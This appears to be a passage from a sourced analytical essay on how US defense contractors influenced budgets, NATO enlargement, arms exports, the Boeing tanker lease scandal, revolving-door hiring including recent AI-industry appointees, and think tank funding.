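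The Seawolf submarine and the B-2 bomber show that Congress and a shipyard's needs could keep weapons in production after their original purpose had gone. People often cite the two as proof that weapons programs never end, but supporters saved only a small part of each. The Navy got about a tenth of the Seawolfs it had planned, and the Air Force got about a sixth of its bombers.

The V-22 Osprey is a better example of a contractor victory. It takes off like a helicopter and flies like an airplane, and the Marine Corps wanted it to carry troops. Dick Cheney, Bush's defense secretary, tried to cancel it in 1989 and kept trying until he left office, but Congress continued to pay for it. Its makers, Bell and Boeing, had factories in Texas and Pennsylvania, and members from both states fought for it. Clinton kept the program, and the Osprey entered service in 2007. All three sides of the iron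 triangle had defended it: the military service, the contractors and their representatives in Congress. The Marines did need to replace their old helicopters, so they would probably have received some new aircraft anyway, but without those allies in Congress it would probably not have been the V-22.

Cheney had more success with the A-12, a stealth attack aircraft for the Navy. He canceled it in January 1991 because nobody could tell him what it would cost to continue, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics, two of the country's largest contractors, could not save it. The A-12 was over budget and behind schedule, so its supporters could not easily rebut Cheney's case for canceling it.

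Cancellations like this were uncommon. Mullins finds that Congress frustrated Cheney's wider effort to end whole programs, and that Clinton's first budget revived some of them and stretched production of others over more years. Stretching a program saves money in the short run and keeps a factory open, but usually raises the cost of each aircraft or ship. Contractors therefore had more success preserving programs than preserving the spending on them.

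### The floor under the budget

The cuts stopped at a level some critics found surprisingly high. In fiscal 2001 dollars, the 1998 budget was $291 billion, compared with $288 billion in 1955, the low point after the Korean War, and $275 billion in 1975, the low point after Vietnam. The United States faced a powerful Soviet Union in both earlier years. Because it had far fewer troops in 1998 than in 1975, its budget per person on active duty was about 60 percent higher.

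In the early 1990s, some analysts thought defense spending might fall another 40 percent by 2001, but it fell by less than 20 percent. In 1995 Mike Moore, the editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, complained that military spending had not fallen as fast as one would expect. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Percentages of Reality* replied that the Pentagon's budget was about 40 percent below its Cold War peak. The magazine seems to have overstated the cut, which was 33 percent by then according to the Congressional Research Service's figures. That was still a very large cut, though Moore described it as modest.

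Successive presidents' plans help explain why spending stopped falling where it did. In January 1992 Bush planned to give the Pentagon $275 billion in 1997. Clinton's first plan, in March 1993, reduced that to $233 billion. The Pentagon eventually received $258 billion, $25 billion more than Clinton had first proposed. By then Republicans, who favored higher spending, had won control of Congress, and Clinton had raised some of his own plans.

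Contractors welcomed the extra money, but the Pentagon's spending suggests that they did not determine where the cuts stopped. An industry with that much influence would have protected procurement first. Procurement instead took the deepest cut, while operations and maintenance grew from 27 percent of the budget to 36 percent. That account pays for fuel, training, repairs and other daily costs of running the armed forces, which were enforcing no-fly zones over Iraq and keeping peace in Bosnia. Some of the money goes to contractors for services, so they had some stake in it. But the missions the government gave its forces and the cost of a modern volunteer army did more than weapons sales to keep the budget from falling further.

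### Whether the industry was waiting

A more cynical reading is that the industry accepted a few bad years because it expected spending to recover. The research budget offers some support for this, since it fell by only 16 percent. Companies therefore kept designing new aircraft, including the F-22 fighter, that the Pentagon would later have to buy or abandon. In 1995 GAO reported that the Pentagon already expected its procurement budget to grow by 47 percent between 1996 and 2001, although the United States had no major military rival at the time.

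Defense spending began to recover before any new enemy appeared. Procurement started to rise in 1998, and the total defense budget grew by 5.6 percent in 1999. The federal government had just moved from deficit to surplus, and weapons from the Reagan years were getting old. Even so, the Pentagon's request for procurement in 2001 was only a third higher than its 1996 procurement budget, well short of the growth it had forecast.

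Defense contractors did not act as though they expected spending to boom. They closed factories and sold whole divisions that they would have needed if spending were about to rise again. In 1998 Kent Kresa, the head of Northrop Grumman, said his company expected defense budgets to stay "essentially flat" well into the next century. In February 2000 the Clinton administration planned to keep the budget level after inflation until 2005, at about two-thirds of its 1985 peak.

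The attacks of September 11, 2001, ended that plan, and defense spending grew for the next nine years. Contractors gained enormously from the increase but had no part in causing it. Their main contribution was keeping designs, factories and supporters in Congress while budgets were low, which made it easier for the government to spend the new money on weapons conceived during the Cold War.

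## Contractor lobbying for NATO enlargement and arms exports

As the Pentagon bought fewer weapons in the 1990s, American contractors looked harder for customers abroad. Some of the most promising were Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic, which still flew Soviet aircraft and hoped to join NATO. All three joined in March 1999. Critics argued that arms makers had pushed the United States into enlarging the alliance so that they could sell weapons to its new members.

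Restraint in this case would have meant not extending NATO toward Russia, or extending it more slowly. The Pentagon had a slower option ready, the Partnership for Peace, a program of military cooperation open to every European country, including Russia. It would have postponed any promise to defend new members.

### A lobbyist with two jobs

Bruce Jackson, a former Army intelligence officer and investment banker, joined Martin Marietta in 1993 and stayed on when it merged into Lockheed Martin. Militarist Monitor's *Bruce Jackson* lists him as the company's director of global development from 1997 to 1999. His job was to find new foreign markets, according to The American Prospect's *Minister Without Portfolio*. He also raised money for Bob Dole, the 1996 Republican presidential candidate.

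In October 1996 Jackson offered the White House a private, bipartisan committee to campaign for enlargement. The US Committee to Expand NATO incorporated on November 1, with Jackson as its president. Rosner ran the campaign to win over the Senate from a special office in the State Department, and in *Winning Congressional and Public Support for NATO Enlargement* (2019) he calls the committee a "vital part" of that campaign. The committee held dozens of gatherings for members of Congress, their aides and journalists to meet Central European leaders. It also advertised in newspapers that circulate on Capitol Hill. Jackson later claimed well over 1,000 meetings with members of Congress, according to Evans's Euromoney profile, *Bruce Jackson*.

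The committee and the government worked closely together. Asmus, then a State Department official, recalls in *Opening NATO's Door* that in early 1998 he and Rosner spoke with the committee several times a day about how to answer critics. Stephen Hadley, a committee member whose law firm represented Lockheed, organized an endorsement by sixty retired senior officers. On March 4 the committee counted 72 senators in favor, 13 against and 15 undecided.

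Jackson's two roles led to accusations that the committee was a front for the arms industry. Its bylaws barred contributions from corporations and foreign nationals, and Jackson told Evans that Lockheed had never funded it. He also claimed that the company disapproved of his committee work and tried to fire him. The American Prospect doubts this because Lockheed promoted him to vice president in 1999. The bylaws may well have kept out Lockheed's money, but Jackson was a Lockheed executive throughout the campaign, and the company could expect to benefit from his volunteer work without funding the committee.

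The lobbying totals that critics quoted probably don't show how much contractors spent on promoting NATO enlargement. *Buy Now, Pay Later* (Gottlieb and Malin 1998) cites a newspaper report that the largest contractors spent $51 million on lobbying over two years, mainly to promote enlargement. In *Weapons Businesses*, Weinstein (1998) gives almost the same figure, $50 million over two years, for what the six largest arms makers spent on lobbying Congress. His headline links the industry's money to NATO, but he describes the spending as an investment in shaping American policy in general, at home and abroad. The two figures probably describe the same spending. If so, the total is more likely to cover everything the companies wanted from Congress, including their share of the Pentagon's budget, than mainly enlargement.

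Some of the industry's support went through groups that looked less commercial. Hartung, a longtime critic of the arms trade, reports in *Pentagon Welfare* that Lockheed Martin and the helicopter maker Bell Textron gave money to a foundation set up by the Romanian embassy, and that Boeing funded a Czech-American group. He also writes that Norman Augustine, then Lockheed Martin's chief executive, toured the region in April 1997 and promised to support Romania's bid for NATO membership if it bought an $82 million radar system from his company. Romania got an American loan for the radar, but that July NATO left it out of the first group of new members, largely because the Clinton administration insisted on admitting only three countries.

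### The Senate vote

The Senate approved enlargement on April 30, 1998, by 80 votes to 19. Approval required two-thirds of the senators present, so at least fifteen supporters would have had to switch sides to defeat it.

The lobbying seems to have changed few minds. The committee probably contributed mainly by holding Republican votes, which Jackson and his Republican co-leader, Julie Finley, were well placed to do. The Senate had already endorsed enlargement by 81 votes to 16 in July 1996, three months before Jackson made his offer. But that vote was not binding, and Republicans had supported enlargement partly to help Dole claim the idea as his own. After Dole lost, they had less reason to give a Democratic president a victory. Clinton privately called the final margin "a little misleading" because many of his supporters had been reluctant.

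Lobbying may have mattered more in the vote on an amendment from Senator John Warner, a Republican, that would have barred any further members for at least three years. It lost by 59 votes to 41, so it would have passed if ten senators had switched sides. Passing it might have changed little, since the Senate did not vote on another group of members until 2003.

Gottlieb and Malin blame the result on the opponents' lack of money, power and organization. The opponents were badly organized, but they had prominent allies. George Kennan, the diplomat who had devised the policy of containing the Soviet Union, called enlargement the "most fateful error" of American policy since the Cold War. Rosner cites a count in which 34 newspapers opposed enlargement, 13 wanted to delay the vote and 21 were in favor. Ben Cohen, a founder of the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's, helped pay for full-page advertisements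 against it. Much of the imbalance between the two sides came from the government's own campaign, which collected endorsements from more than three dozen organizations, including veterans' groups, governors and the main federation of trade unions.

The argument over cost was awkward for the contractors, because senators wanted enlargement to be cheap but arms makers would profit only if somebody spent a great deal on new weapons. The administration estimated that enlargement would cost the United States $1.5 billion to $2 billion over a decade, while the libertarian Cato Institute estimated $70 billion. Jackson's committee told taxpayers that their share would come to the price of a candy bar.

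### Who decided, and when

The order of events suggests that contractors did not cause the decision itself. In April 1993, at the opening of the Holocaust Museum in Washington, the Czech president, Vaclav Havel, and the Polish president, Lech Walesa, urged Clinton to admit their countries. Time's *How Clinton Decided on NATO Expansion* reports that they had failed to persuade George Bush, but Clinton was intrigued. In January 1994 he said in Prague that the question was no longer whether NATO would take new members "but when and how". On December 21, 1994, Defense Secretary William Perry learned that the president was committed to rapid expansion after 1996, according to the National Security Archive (2021). Jackson offered his committee 22 months later.

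Perry and most of the Pentagon had preferred to proceed slowly through the Partnership for Peace. The iron triangle model does not fit this well, because the Pentagon, the contractors' main customer, was among the parts of the government most reluctant to enlarge NATO. Hartung concedes that Lockheed Martin and Boeing "did not dream up the idea" of enlargement, though he considers them among its most enthusiastic supporters.

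Scholars disagree about which of the other forces mattered most. In *The U.S. Decision to Enlarge NATO*, Goldgeier (2016) emphasizes a handful of officials, above all Anthony Lake, Clinton's national security adviser, who wanted to enlarge the community of market democracies. Lake and Clinton prevailed over a bureaucracy that was almost entirely opposed. Goldgeier also finds that pressure from Republicans and from Americans of Central and Eastern European descent made enlargement more attractive to White House officials thinking about re-election. Two weeks before the 1996 election, Clinton told a large audience of voters with roots in the region, gathered in Detroit, that new members should enter NATO in 1999.

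Sarotte (2019), in *How to Enlarge NATO*, uses declassified records to explain why supporters of quick, full membership defeated those who wanted a slower approach open to more countries. She cites Russian missteps and pressure from Central and Eastern European leaders, but gives most weight to the 1994 congressional victory of the Republicans, whose manifesto had endorsed enlargement. Her account and Goldgeier's differ partly because Clinton spoke in Prague ten months before those elections, while the decision on how fast to enlarge came afterward.

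Asmus stresses conviction, particularly that of Madeleine Albright, whose family fled Czechoslovakia after the communist coup of 1948. Asmus worked for Albright and plainly admired her, and the policy was settled before she became secretary of state in 1997. But there is little reason to doubt her sincerity, and the Central European governments had an even better reason to support enlargement, because Moscow had dominated them for four decades and they wanted protection in case it tried again.

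The United States would therefore very probably have chosen enlargement even if no contractor had lobbied for it. Lockheed's executive helped to pass a policy that others had made, and at most he changed the size of the majority and the Senate's willingness to admit more countries later.

### Fewer fighters than expected

Hartung expected enlargement to open a weapons market worth $35 billion over ten years, including $8 billion to $10 billion for fighter aircraft. But Aviation Week's *NATO expansion boosts aerospace opportunities* predicted that the three countries would not rush into major purchases.

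In 2003, Poland eventually agreed to buy 48 F-16s from Lockheed Martin. Evans describes a $5.5 billion financing package that JPMorgan arranged and the US government guaranteed, so American taxpayers would bear the loss if Poland failed to repay. A banker involved in the deal understood the good terms as a reward for Polish support in Iraq, though Jackson denied that the purchase had affected Poland's position. Evans also lists Hungary and the Czech Republic as F-16 buyers, but they leased Swedish Gripen fighters instead.

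Jackson argued that arms sales could not explain enlargement because Central Europe was a tiny market compared with Singapore or Israel. The small sales show that joining NATO did not oblige a country to buy American weapons, but they do not prove Jackson's point. Companies lobby for what they expect to earn, and Lockheed was courting the region's air forces in 1996.

### Why the Pentagon favors exports

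The Pentagon had a more direct interest in arms exports than in NATO enlargement, because foreign orders can make its own weapons cheaper. Suppose a fighter factory costs $600 million a year to run, however many aircraft it builds, and each aircraft needs another $30 million in parts and labor. If the Pentagon orders 20 a year, each one costs $60 million. If foreign governments order 20 more, the factory spreads its fixed costs over 40 aircraft and the price of each falls to $45 million, which saves the Pentagon $300 million a year. Foreign orders also give workers practice, which makes them faster, and can keep a factory open until the Pentagon needs it again.

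Economies of scale give even an Air Force officer with no prospect of a job at Lockheed a good reason to want Poland to buy F-16s. Chip makers now make a similar argument about scale when they oppose limits on AI chip exports.

The saving shrinks if the foreign buyer insists on doing part of the work. Contractors often agree to this, or promise other investment in the buyer's economy, in arrangements called offsets. Hartung cites a 1997 Commerce Department report that put offsets at more than 80 percent of the value of American arms sales. Some government offers also saved nothing on new aircraft. In 1997 the Clinton administration was willing to lend Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic used F-16s or F-18s free for five years, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Americans Get Creative In Opening Arms Markets*. Such a loan would help the manufacturer only if the borrowers later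 bought the same type.

### Attempts to limit arms sales

President Carter made the most ambitious attempt to restrain exports. In May 1977 he announced that the United States would treat arms sales as an exceptional tool of foreign policy and cap their total value, exempting NATO allies and a few other countries. Other suppliers could take the business, so in December he opened talks with the Soviet Union on joint limits.

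The negotiators met four times in a year and made some progress on general principles. At the last meeting, in Mexico City in December 1978, the Soviet delegation wanted to discuss sales to countries near its own borders, including China. The White House, which was days away from announcing full diplomatic relations with China, refused to let the American delegation do so. The talks never resumed, and Reagan dropped Carter's policy of limiting arms exports in 1981. Contractors disliked the limits, but rivalry between the American and Soviet governments and a dispute within Carter's administration are enough to explain why the talks failed.

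One limit from that period lasted much longer, an unofficial ban on selling advanced fighters to Latin America. Reagan made an exception for Venezuela, but the ban otherwise held for nearly twenty years, until Clinton replaced it with case-by-case decisions in August 1997. American manufacturers were short of orders at home by then and wanted the business, and Chile later bought ten F-16s. There were other arguments for the change. Elected governments had replaced most of the region's military rulers, and European companies were competing for the same customers, so the ban might have ended soon anyway.

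In February 1995, the Clinton administration officially accepted the industry's needs as a reason to sell arms. Its arms transfer policy required officials to consider how approving or refusing a sale would affect American defense companies, as well as regional stability and human rights. The Pentagon's interest in lower prices could have produced this rule without much lobbying. The rule still weakened restraint on arms exports, because a sale that did little for American security could now gain support if it kept a factory open.

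Contractors had a much larger part in the loan guarantee program that Congress created the same year. The program let the government guarantee up to $15 billion of loans to foreign buyers of American weapons, repaying the lenders if a buyer defaulted. An official advisory committee chaired by Augustine, then at Martin Marietta, had recommended the idea in 1988, and the industry lobbied for it until it passed. Senator Dale Bumpers, a Democrat, tried to remove the program from the Pentagon's spending bill and lost 58 to 41.

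Hartung calculates that the senators who voted to keep the program received an average of $18,113 from arms exporters in the 1995–96 election cycle, compared with $7,731 for those who voted against it. These averages do not show that the money bought votes, because companies give to politicians who already agree with them, and senators from states with weapons factories had their own reasons to support exports. The industry's seven years of lobbying are better evidence of its influence, since the program answered no new foreign danger and its most obvious beneficiaries had proposed it. The program would probably not have existed without them. However, the guarantee only made it easier to finance sales that were already permitted.

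Arms exports have grown greatly since then. The State Department reported $117.9 billion in sales through the US government in fiscal 2024, up from $80.9 billion the year before. It also reported $200.8 billion in direct sales by companies, though that figure covers licenses, and companies do not deliver everything they are licensed to sell. Much of the recent demand followed Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, after which Poland ordered large numbers of American tanks, helicopters and rocket launchers. Kennan had warned that enlargement would turn Russia against the West. If he was right, the policy helped to create this demand. But Rosner, who helped carry out the policy, finds surprisingly little careful research on whether enlargement drove Russia's hostility or merely gave its leaders something to complain about.

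## The revolving door between the Pentagon and industry

Heidi Grant went from directing the Pentagon agency that reviews and promotes foreign arms sales to working for Boeing "quite literally overnight", according to POGO's *The Pentagon's Revolving Door Keeps Spinning*. The agency handled an average of $50.9 billion a year from 2017 to 2020. POGO, a watchdog group, criticizes such moves, but most are legal, and outsiders can rarely tell whether they change what the government buys. The Air Force's plan to lease tanker aircraft from Boeing is clearer than most cases because the official at its center confessed.

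### The Boeing tanker lease

In 2001, the Air Force's aerial refueling tankers were aging, but the president's budget contained no money to replace them. Late that year, congressional appropriators added a clause to the defense spending bill that let the Air Force lease up to 100 Boeing 767s as tankers. In a 2004 Senate speech, *Investigation Into Air Force Leasing of Boeing Aerial Refueling Tankers*, Senator John McCain blamed the clause on Boeing's lobbying and on help from Darleen Druyun, who had been the Air Force's second-ranking procurement official.

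Druyun also negotiated the lease for the government. In September 2002 her daughter, who worked for Boeing, emailed the company's chief financial officer, Michael Sears, about the kind of job her mother would accept. Druyun and Sears met in a private room at Orlando's airport on October 17. According to the U.S. Department of Justice (2005), she told him that she was still handling Boeing's business and that they should not discuss a job, but he continued. She retired from the Air Force the next month and joined Boeing's missile defense business in January. Tufts University's *The Boeing Tanker Case* puts her pay at $250,000 a year plus a $50,000 signing bonus.

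Druyun at first denied favoring Boeing but changed her account after failing a lie detector test, according to Government Executive's *Ex-Pentagon procurement executive gets jail time* (2004). She admitted accepting a higher price for the tankers than she thought appropriate, as a "parting gift" to Boeing, and giving the company another manufacturer's pricing data. Jablonski, in *Former Air Force official gets nine months in prison*, adds that her conduct affected three other Boeing programs. Boeing employed both her daughter and her daughter's future husband, and their jobs had influenced her decisions.

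### What the lease would have cost

Under the plan, a trust would borrow money, buy each tanker from Boeing for $131 million and lease it to the Air Force for six years. The Air Force would pay $126 million in rent per tanker and then about $35 million to keep it, or $161 million in all. The Congressional Budget Office (2003) estimated that the Air Force could buy the same aircraft outright for $131 million.

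After inflation, leasing all 100 tankers and later buying them would cost $21.5 billion, compared with $15.9 billion for buying them outright. But much of the lease money would be due later, and a dollar paid in ten years costs the government less than a dollar paid today. After adjusting for this, CBO estimated the extra cost at $1.3 billion to $2 billion, whereas the Air Force had told Congress it was $150 million.

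Nearly all of the extra $30 million per aircraft was interest. CBO assumed that Boeing would receive $131 million whether the aircraft were leased or bought, so its estimate does not measure Druyun's gift, which would have raised the cost of both. It is also unclear how much of her gift remained in the final price, because a White House budget official took over the negotiations after she left.

The Air Force preferred the lease because the federal budget records a purchase in full when the government commits to it, but records rent year by year. Over the first five years, the budget would have shown $17.3 billion for a purchase through the trust but only $1.5 billion for a lease. The Air Force could therefore get new tankers without giving up other programs. CBO concluded that the deal was in effect a purchase and failed four of the six tests for a lease. One of the failed tests required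 a private market for the aircraft, and there was none because airlines do not refuel their planes in flight.

Boeing (2003) argued that leasing would deliver the tankers five years sooner and save $5.5 billion in maintenance on the old ones. But a Pentagon advisory panel found that the Air Force had overstated the corrosion in its existing fleet, and saw no compelling reason to start replacing those planes before a proper study.

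### How the Senate exposed the deal

Three of the four congressional committees that had to approve the lease did so without looking at the contract. The Senate Armed Services Committee, chaired by Republican John Warner, refused. McCain, a member, pressed the administration for its internal messages, and the committee had received about 3,000 of them by late 2004, according to Government Executive's *Senator reveals Air Force-Boeing e-mail exchanges, demands accountability* (2004).

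Boeing disclosed the improper job talks in November 2003, when it fired Druyun and Sears. The Pentagon then put the plan on hold, and its inspector general told Congress that the contracts were "not a good deal" for taxpayers (Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General, 2005).

Druyun received a prison sentence of nine months and Sears one of four months. In 2006 Boeing agreed to pay $615 million in a settlement with the U.S. Department of Justice, and prosecutors agreed not to charge the company. The payment covered both the tanker case and accusations that Boeing had obtained a competitor's documents during a contest for rocket launches.

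### Favors, access and a shared outlook

Druyun's favors for a future employer can explain the price she accepted, but not the whole lease plan. Congress had authorized the lease months before she discussed a job with Sears, and the emails show that her superiors wanted it too. FlightGlobal reports that the inspector general mainly blamed four officials, including Air Force Secretary James Roche.

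The emails also show how former officials can use private access to help a company. Rudy deLeon, deputy defense secretary until 2001, ran Boeing's Washington office, and Paul Weaver, a former director of the Air National Guard, lobbied for the company. In May 2003 Weaver asked Roche whether deLeon should call in "the big guns" against Michael Wynne, a Pentagon official who was questioning the price. Roche replied that it was time for them "to quash Wynne". A competitor without such contacts could not have offered Roche this help so easily.

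Roche had come from Northrop Grumman, a rival of Boeing. He had told the Senate that he believed in competition, but in private he wrote "Go Boeing!" to an executive at Raytheon. He wanted new tankers quickly and regarded the lease's critics as enemies. An official with that outlook can serve a contractor's interests without expecting anything in return, and he may bring the outlook from an earlier job. Thomas White, for example, favored private ownership of the utilities on Army bases both as an Enron executive and later as secretary of the Army.

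The lease would have weakened the rule that purchases appear promptly in the budget and the practice of studying alternatives before buying. Boeing and the Air Force's leaders both pushed against these restraints, but they failed because one committee refused to approve the contract. The Air Force would probably have sought new tankers even if Druyun had never wanted a job at Boeing. A European-American team won a new competition, but Boeing had the result overturned, and the Air Force eventually bought tankers based on the 767.

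### How many officials take these jobs

GAO's *Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2021) used tax records to find how many people who left the Pentagon between 2014 and 2019 went to work for contractors. In 2019, 14 large contractors employed 1,718 people who had left senior or procurement posts, of whom only 75 were generals or admirals. The 1,718 made up less than 2 percent of the officials who had left such posts and about 0.1 percent of the companies' workforces.

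These former officials worked mostly at companies that develop weapons. Raytheon employed 315 of them, and L3Harris, with about $4 billion in Pentagon contracts, employed 168. Atlantic Diving Supply had $3.1 billion in contracts, mostly for commercial goods and services, but employed no more than ten. The Pentagon can compare prices when it buys ordinary goods, but when it orders a new radar it has to judge whether the company can deliver what it promises. Former officials are more useful to the radar maker, either because they can influence that judgment or because they understand what the military needs.

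An earlier GAO survey found that 52 contractors employed 2,435 former officials in 2006. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that at least 422 of them could have worked on contracts related to their old agencies, and at least nine on contracts they had once overseen. GAO did not conclude that any of them had broken the law. The two surveys covered different numbers of companies, so comparing them does not show whether such moves have become more common.

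The careers of retired generals are hard to track. POGO's *Brass Parachutes* says its list of senior officials who joined contractors is certainly incomplete, because public sources depend largely on what companies and individuals choose to report. Some companies do not know how many former officials they employ. Ten contractors told GAO that they employed 816 former officials who might be subject to restrictions, but GAO found 1,149.

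### What investors expect from an appointment

Luechinger and Moser (2012), in *The Value of the Revolving Door*, used share prices to study whether companies benefit from their connections, something head counts cannot show. They collected every Senate-confirmed Pentagon appointment from George H. W. Bush's presidency to Obama's and found 85 cases that linked an appointee to a publicly traded company.

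For each company, they first measured how its shares usually moved with the stock market. They then calculated the abnormal return on the day of the announcement:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Here *a* and *b* describe how the share usually behaved before the news. If *a* is zero and *b* is 1.2, the share should rise by 1.2 percent when the market rises by 1 percent. If the share rises by 2 percent instead, the abnormal return is 0.8 percent.

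Luechinger and Moser found that when someone from a company received a Pentagon post, the company's shares gained an average of 0.82 percent more than expected. For a company worth $10 billion, that is $82 million. Companies that hired former Pentagon officials gained 0.79 percent, though this result was statistically weaker. The researchers excluded days with other major company news, and found no gain when they repeated the test for appointees on earlier dates. The gain also remained after they subtracted the movement of the company's industry, so investors expected the appointee's company to benefit more than the rest of its industry.

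The study measures what investors expected, which may differ from what the appointees did. Investors may have expected favors, or they may have expected an official to honestly prefer the kind of equipment he knew best. Other evidence is mixed. *Does the revolving door swing both ways?* (Houston and Ferris, 2015) found long-term gains for companies that hired former politicians, but none for companies whose managers entered politics. A study that Luechinger and Moser cite found that news about Vice President Dick Cheney's health had no significant effect on the share prices of companies connected to him.

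### The case for hiring from industry

The government has good reasons to hire people who have worked for its suppliers. An official who has never built an aircraft may not notice when a company's schedule is impossible. Loren Thompson, a defense analyst, said of one nominee from Raytheon that without industry experience "you're lacking critical insight", though he also thought such experience would inevitably affect an official's judgment. GAO finds that the Pentagon also benefits when its officials leave for industry, because they help it communicate with contractors.

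An industry background does not always make an official generous to contractors. William Perry, who told contractors in 1993 to expect lower budgets, returned to the board of United Technologies after he left the Pentagon. John Deutch, another Pentagon official of the time, is a better example of the revolving door affecting policy. He approved the policy of helping to pay for defense mergers, which the head of Martin Marietta had proposed, and he had been on that company's advisory board. However, the policy extended an older practice.

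### Cooling-off rules and their gaps

Federal law limits what former officials may do for a new employer. GAO describes these main restrictions.

| What the rule forbids | Whom it covers | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Taking pay from a contractor | Officials who held certain procurement roles or made certain decisions involving that contractor and more than $10 million | 1 year |
| Trying to influence their old agency for someone else | Senior officials | 1 year |
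| Lobbying on Pentagon matters | Generals, admirals and civilians of equal rank | 1 or 2 years, depending on rank |
| Representing someone on a contract they were responsible for in their last year | All former officials | 2 years |
| Representing someone on a contract they worked on personally and substantially | All former officials | Life |

The bans on representation leave a large gap because former officials may still advise companies behind the scenes. An official who managed a Pentagon contract can later help the contractor with that contract, as long as he does not contact the agency or share confidential information. The 2017 lobbying law also forbids some behind-the-scenes work, but only for the most senior officials. About 94 percent of the former officials in GAO's 2021 count had held lower-ranking procurement posts.

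The one-year ban on pay doesn't cover pay from divisions of the company that make different products. GAO's *DOD Revolving Door* (1990) found that an earlier law had kept few people from taking contractor jobs. The present rules also mostly restrict what people do in those jobs.

Enforcement is hard to judge because the Pentagon's inspector general does not track the number of violations. In 2017 a Pentagon product manager sought a job at Amazon while working on a large cloud computing contract, and made false statements about it. The inspector general referred the case to the Justice Department, which declined to prosecute.

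People who enter government from industry normally have to stay out of decisions about their former employers, and the Senate Armed Services Committee has required nominees to sell their shares in Pentagon contractors. But officials can get waivers. Donald Winter, a Northrop Grumman executive who became secretary of the Navy, received one that let him take part in decisions about his old company. William Lynn, a Raytheon executive, received one on the day that President Obama tightened the rules.

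### AI appointments in 2025 and 2026

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that several people with ties to AI and defense technology have taken government posts under President Trump.

| Person | Government role | Industry connection |
|---|---|---|
| Steve Feinberg | Deputy secretary of defense | Co-founded a private equity firm that invests heavily in Pentagon contractors |
| Michael Obadal | Under secretary of the Army | Worked at the weapons maker Anduril |
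| Michael Kratsios | White House science and technology adviser | Was an executive at Scale AI, an AI company with defense business |
| David Sacks | Co-chair of the president's science and technology council | Invests in defense technology |
| Andrew Bosworth, Bob McGrew, Shyam Sankar, Kevin Weil | Army officers who advise on technology | Meta; formerly OpenAI; Palantir; formerly OpenAI |
| Marc Andreessen, Blake Masters, Theo Wold | Members of the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon | Two technology investors; Palantir |

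Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, is a former Uber executive. People have also moved from government to industry. Christian Brose, who advised McCain and was staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee, is now Anduril's chief strategy officer.

These connections do not show that anyone has favored a company. Most involve investors and military technology firms rather than frontier labs, so they are stronger evidence of an alliance between the government and those firms than of one between the government and the labs. OpenAI is linked to the Army group through two former employees.

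The Pentagon has adopted several policies that these companies wanted, including faster purchasing with fewer procedural checks. Sankar called for such changes in 2024, before he joined the Army. The new appointees may have sped up the change, but the Pentagon had already been trying for years, under presidents of both parties, to buy more quickly from technology companies.

In the tanker case, the revolving door's best-documented effect was on price. In AI, its effect on policy could matter more, because some of these officials advise on rules for the technology as well as on purchases. Sacks, an investor, made changes to an executive order on government review of new AI models before Trump signed it, for example. The order asked for voluntary cooperation and was milder than an earlier proposal, but Trump's administration already opposed most AI regulation and might have weakened the proposal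 without him.

Cooling-off rules would do little about this kind of influence because they apply after people leave government. Senators can question nominees about their investments and demand that they sell, but Sacks and the members of the Defense Policy Board hold advisory posts that do not require Senate confirmation.

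## Contractor money in think tanks

Many officials who leave the Pentagon go to a think tank, a research institute that tries to influence public policy, and return to government when their party next wins the presidency. Contractors help fund these institutes, as they did some of the groups that campaigned for missile defense. Critics argue that the money tilts expert opinion toward more weapons, but contractors may simply be paying experts who already agreed with them.

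### What think tanks supply

Members of Congress vote on many subjects that they and their staff have no time to study. Think tank analysts advise them on bills and testify at their hearings. Analysts sometimes write the hearing questions or help draft a law, according to the Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money*, a 2025 study. Reporters call the same analysts for comment. Some think tanks also plan for the next administration. The conservative Heritage Foundation drafted a long program for Reagan before he took office and another for Trump's second term.

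Think tank analysts are persuasive partly because they seem to have no stake in what they recommend. A Lockheed executive who asked Congress to buy more missiles would sound like a salesman, while a scholar who asked for the same thing might not. Funding scholars also attracts less attention than lobbying. Lobbyists have to register and list the bills they worked on, but a think tank can legally keep its donors secret.

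### How much contractors give

Quincy is itself a think tank that argues for a less military foreign policy, so it has a reason to look for contractor influence. For the 2025 study, its researchers chose fifty prominent American think tanks and added up the donations each reported from 2019 to 2023. Many think tanks report only a range for each donor, such as $250,000 to $499,999, and in those cases the researchers counted the lower figure.

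| Donors | Total, 2019–2023 | Largest recipients |
|---|---|---|
| US government | $1.49 billion | RAND, more than $1.4 billion |
| Foreign governments | $110 million | Atlantic Council, $20.8 million; Brookings Institution, $17.1 million |
| Large Pentagon contractors | $34.7 million | Atlantic Council, $10.2 million; Center for a New American Security, $6.6 million; Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), $4.1 million |

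Most of the government money came from the Pentagon and went to RAND, which runs research centers for federal agencies. Contractors gave about $7 million a year, an average of $140,000 per institute, and three institutes received 60 percent of it. The true total is higher, because 18 of the 50 institutes name no donors. Institutes that name no donors supplied 34 percent of the think tank witnesses before the House Foreign Affairs Committee from 2021 to 2024.

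Quincy's researchers wrote in the study that their data did not imply causation. Quincy was less careful in March 2026, when it extended the count to 75 think tanks. Its *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026) suggested that donations from contractors and foreign governments might explain why so many think tanks had backed the American attack on Iran the month before. But three think tanks that it accused of promoting the war do not disclose their donors, so Quincy's figures cannot show how much, if anything, contractors gave them.

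### Whom reporters quoted on Ukraine

An earlier study, the Quincy Institute's *Defense Contractor Funded Think Tanks Dominate Ukraine Debate*, counted how often three national newspapers mentioned 33 leading foreign policy institutes in articles about military responses to the war in Ukraine, from March 2022 to January 2023. Of 1,247 mentions, 1,064 were of institutes with money from the defense sector and 147 were of institutes without it. The study concluded that the newspapers were more than seven times as likely to cite a funded institute.

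Much of that gap exists because most leading institutes take such money. The 21 funded institutes the study identified averaged 51 mentions each, while the six unfunded ones averaged about 25. The unfunded average depends heavily on Human Rights Watch, which documents war crimes and took no position on arming Ukraine. It accounts for 118 of the group's 147 mentions, and the other five institutes averaged only about six each.

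The division into funded and unfunded institutes is also crude. RAND counts as funded because it works for the Pentagon, although it refuses money from companies whose main business is supplying the Pentagon. The Carnegie Endowment counts as funded, but contractors supply less than 1 percent of its income. None of its experts called for more military spending or arms sales in the ten most recent mentions that the researchers read.

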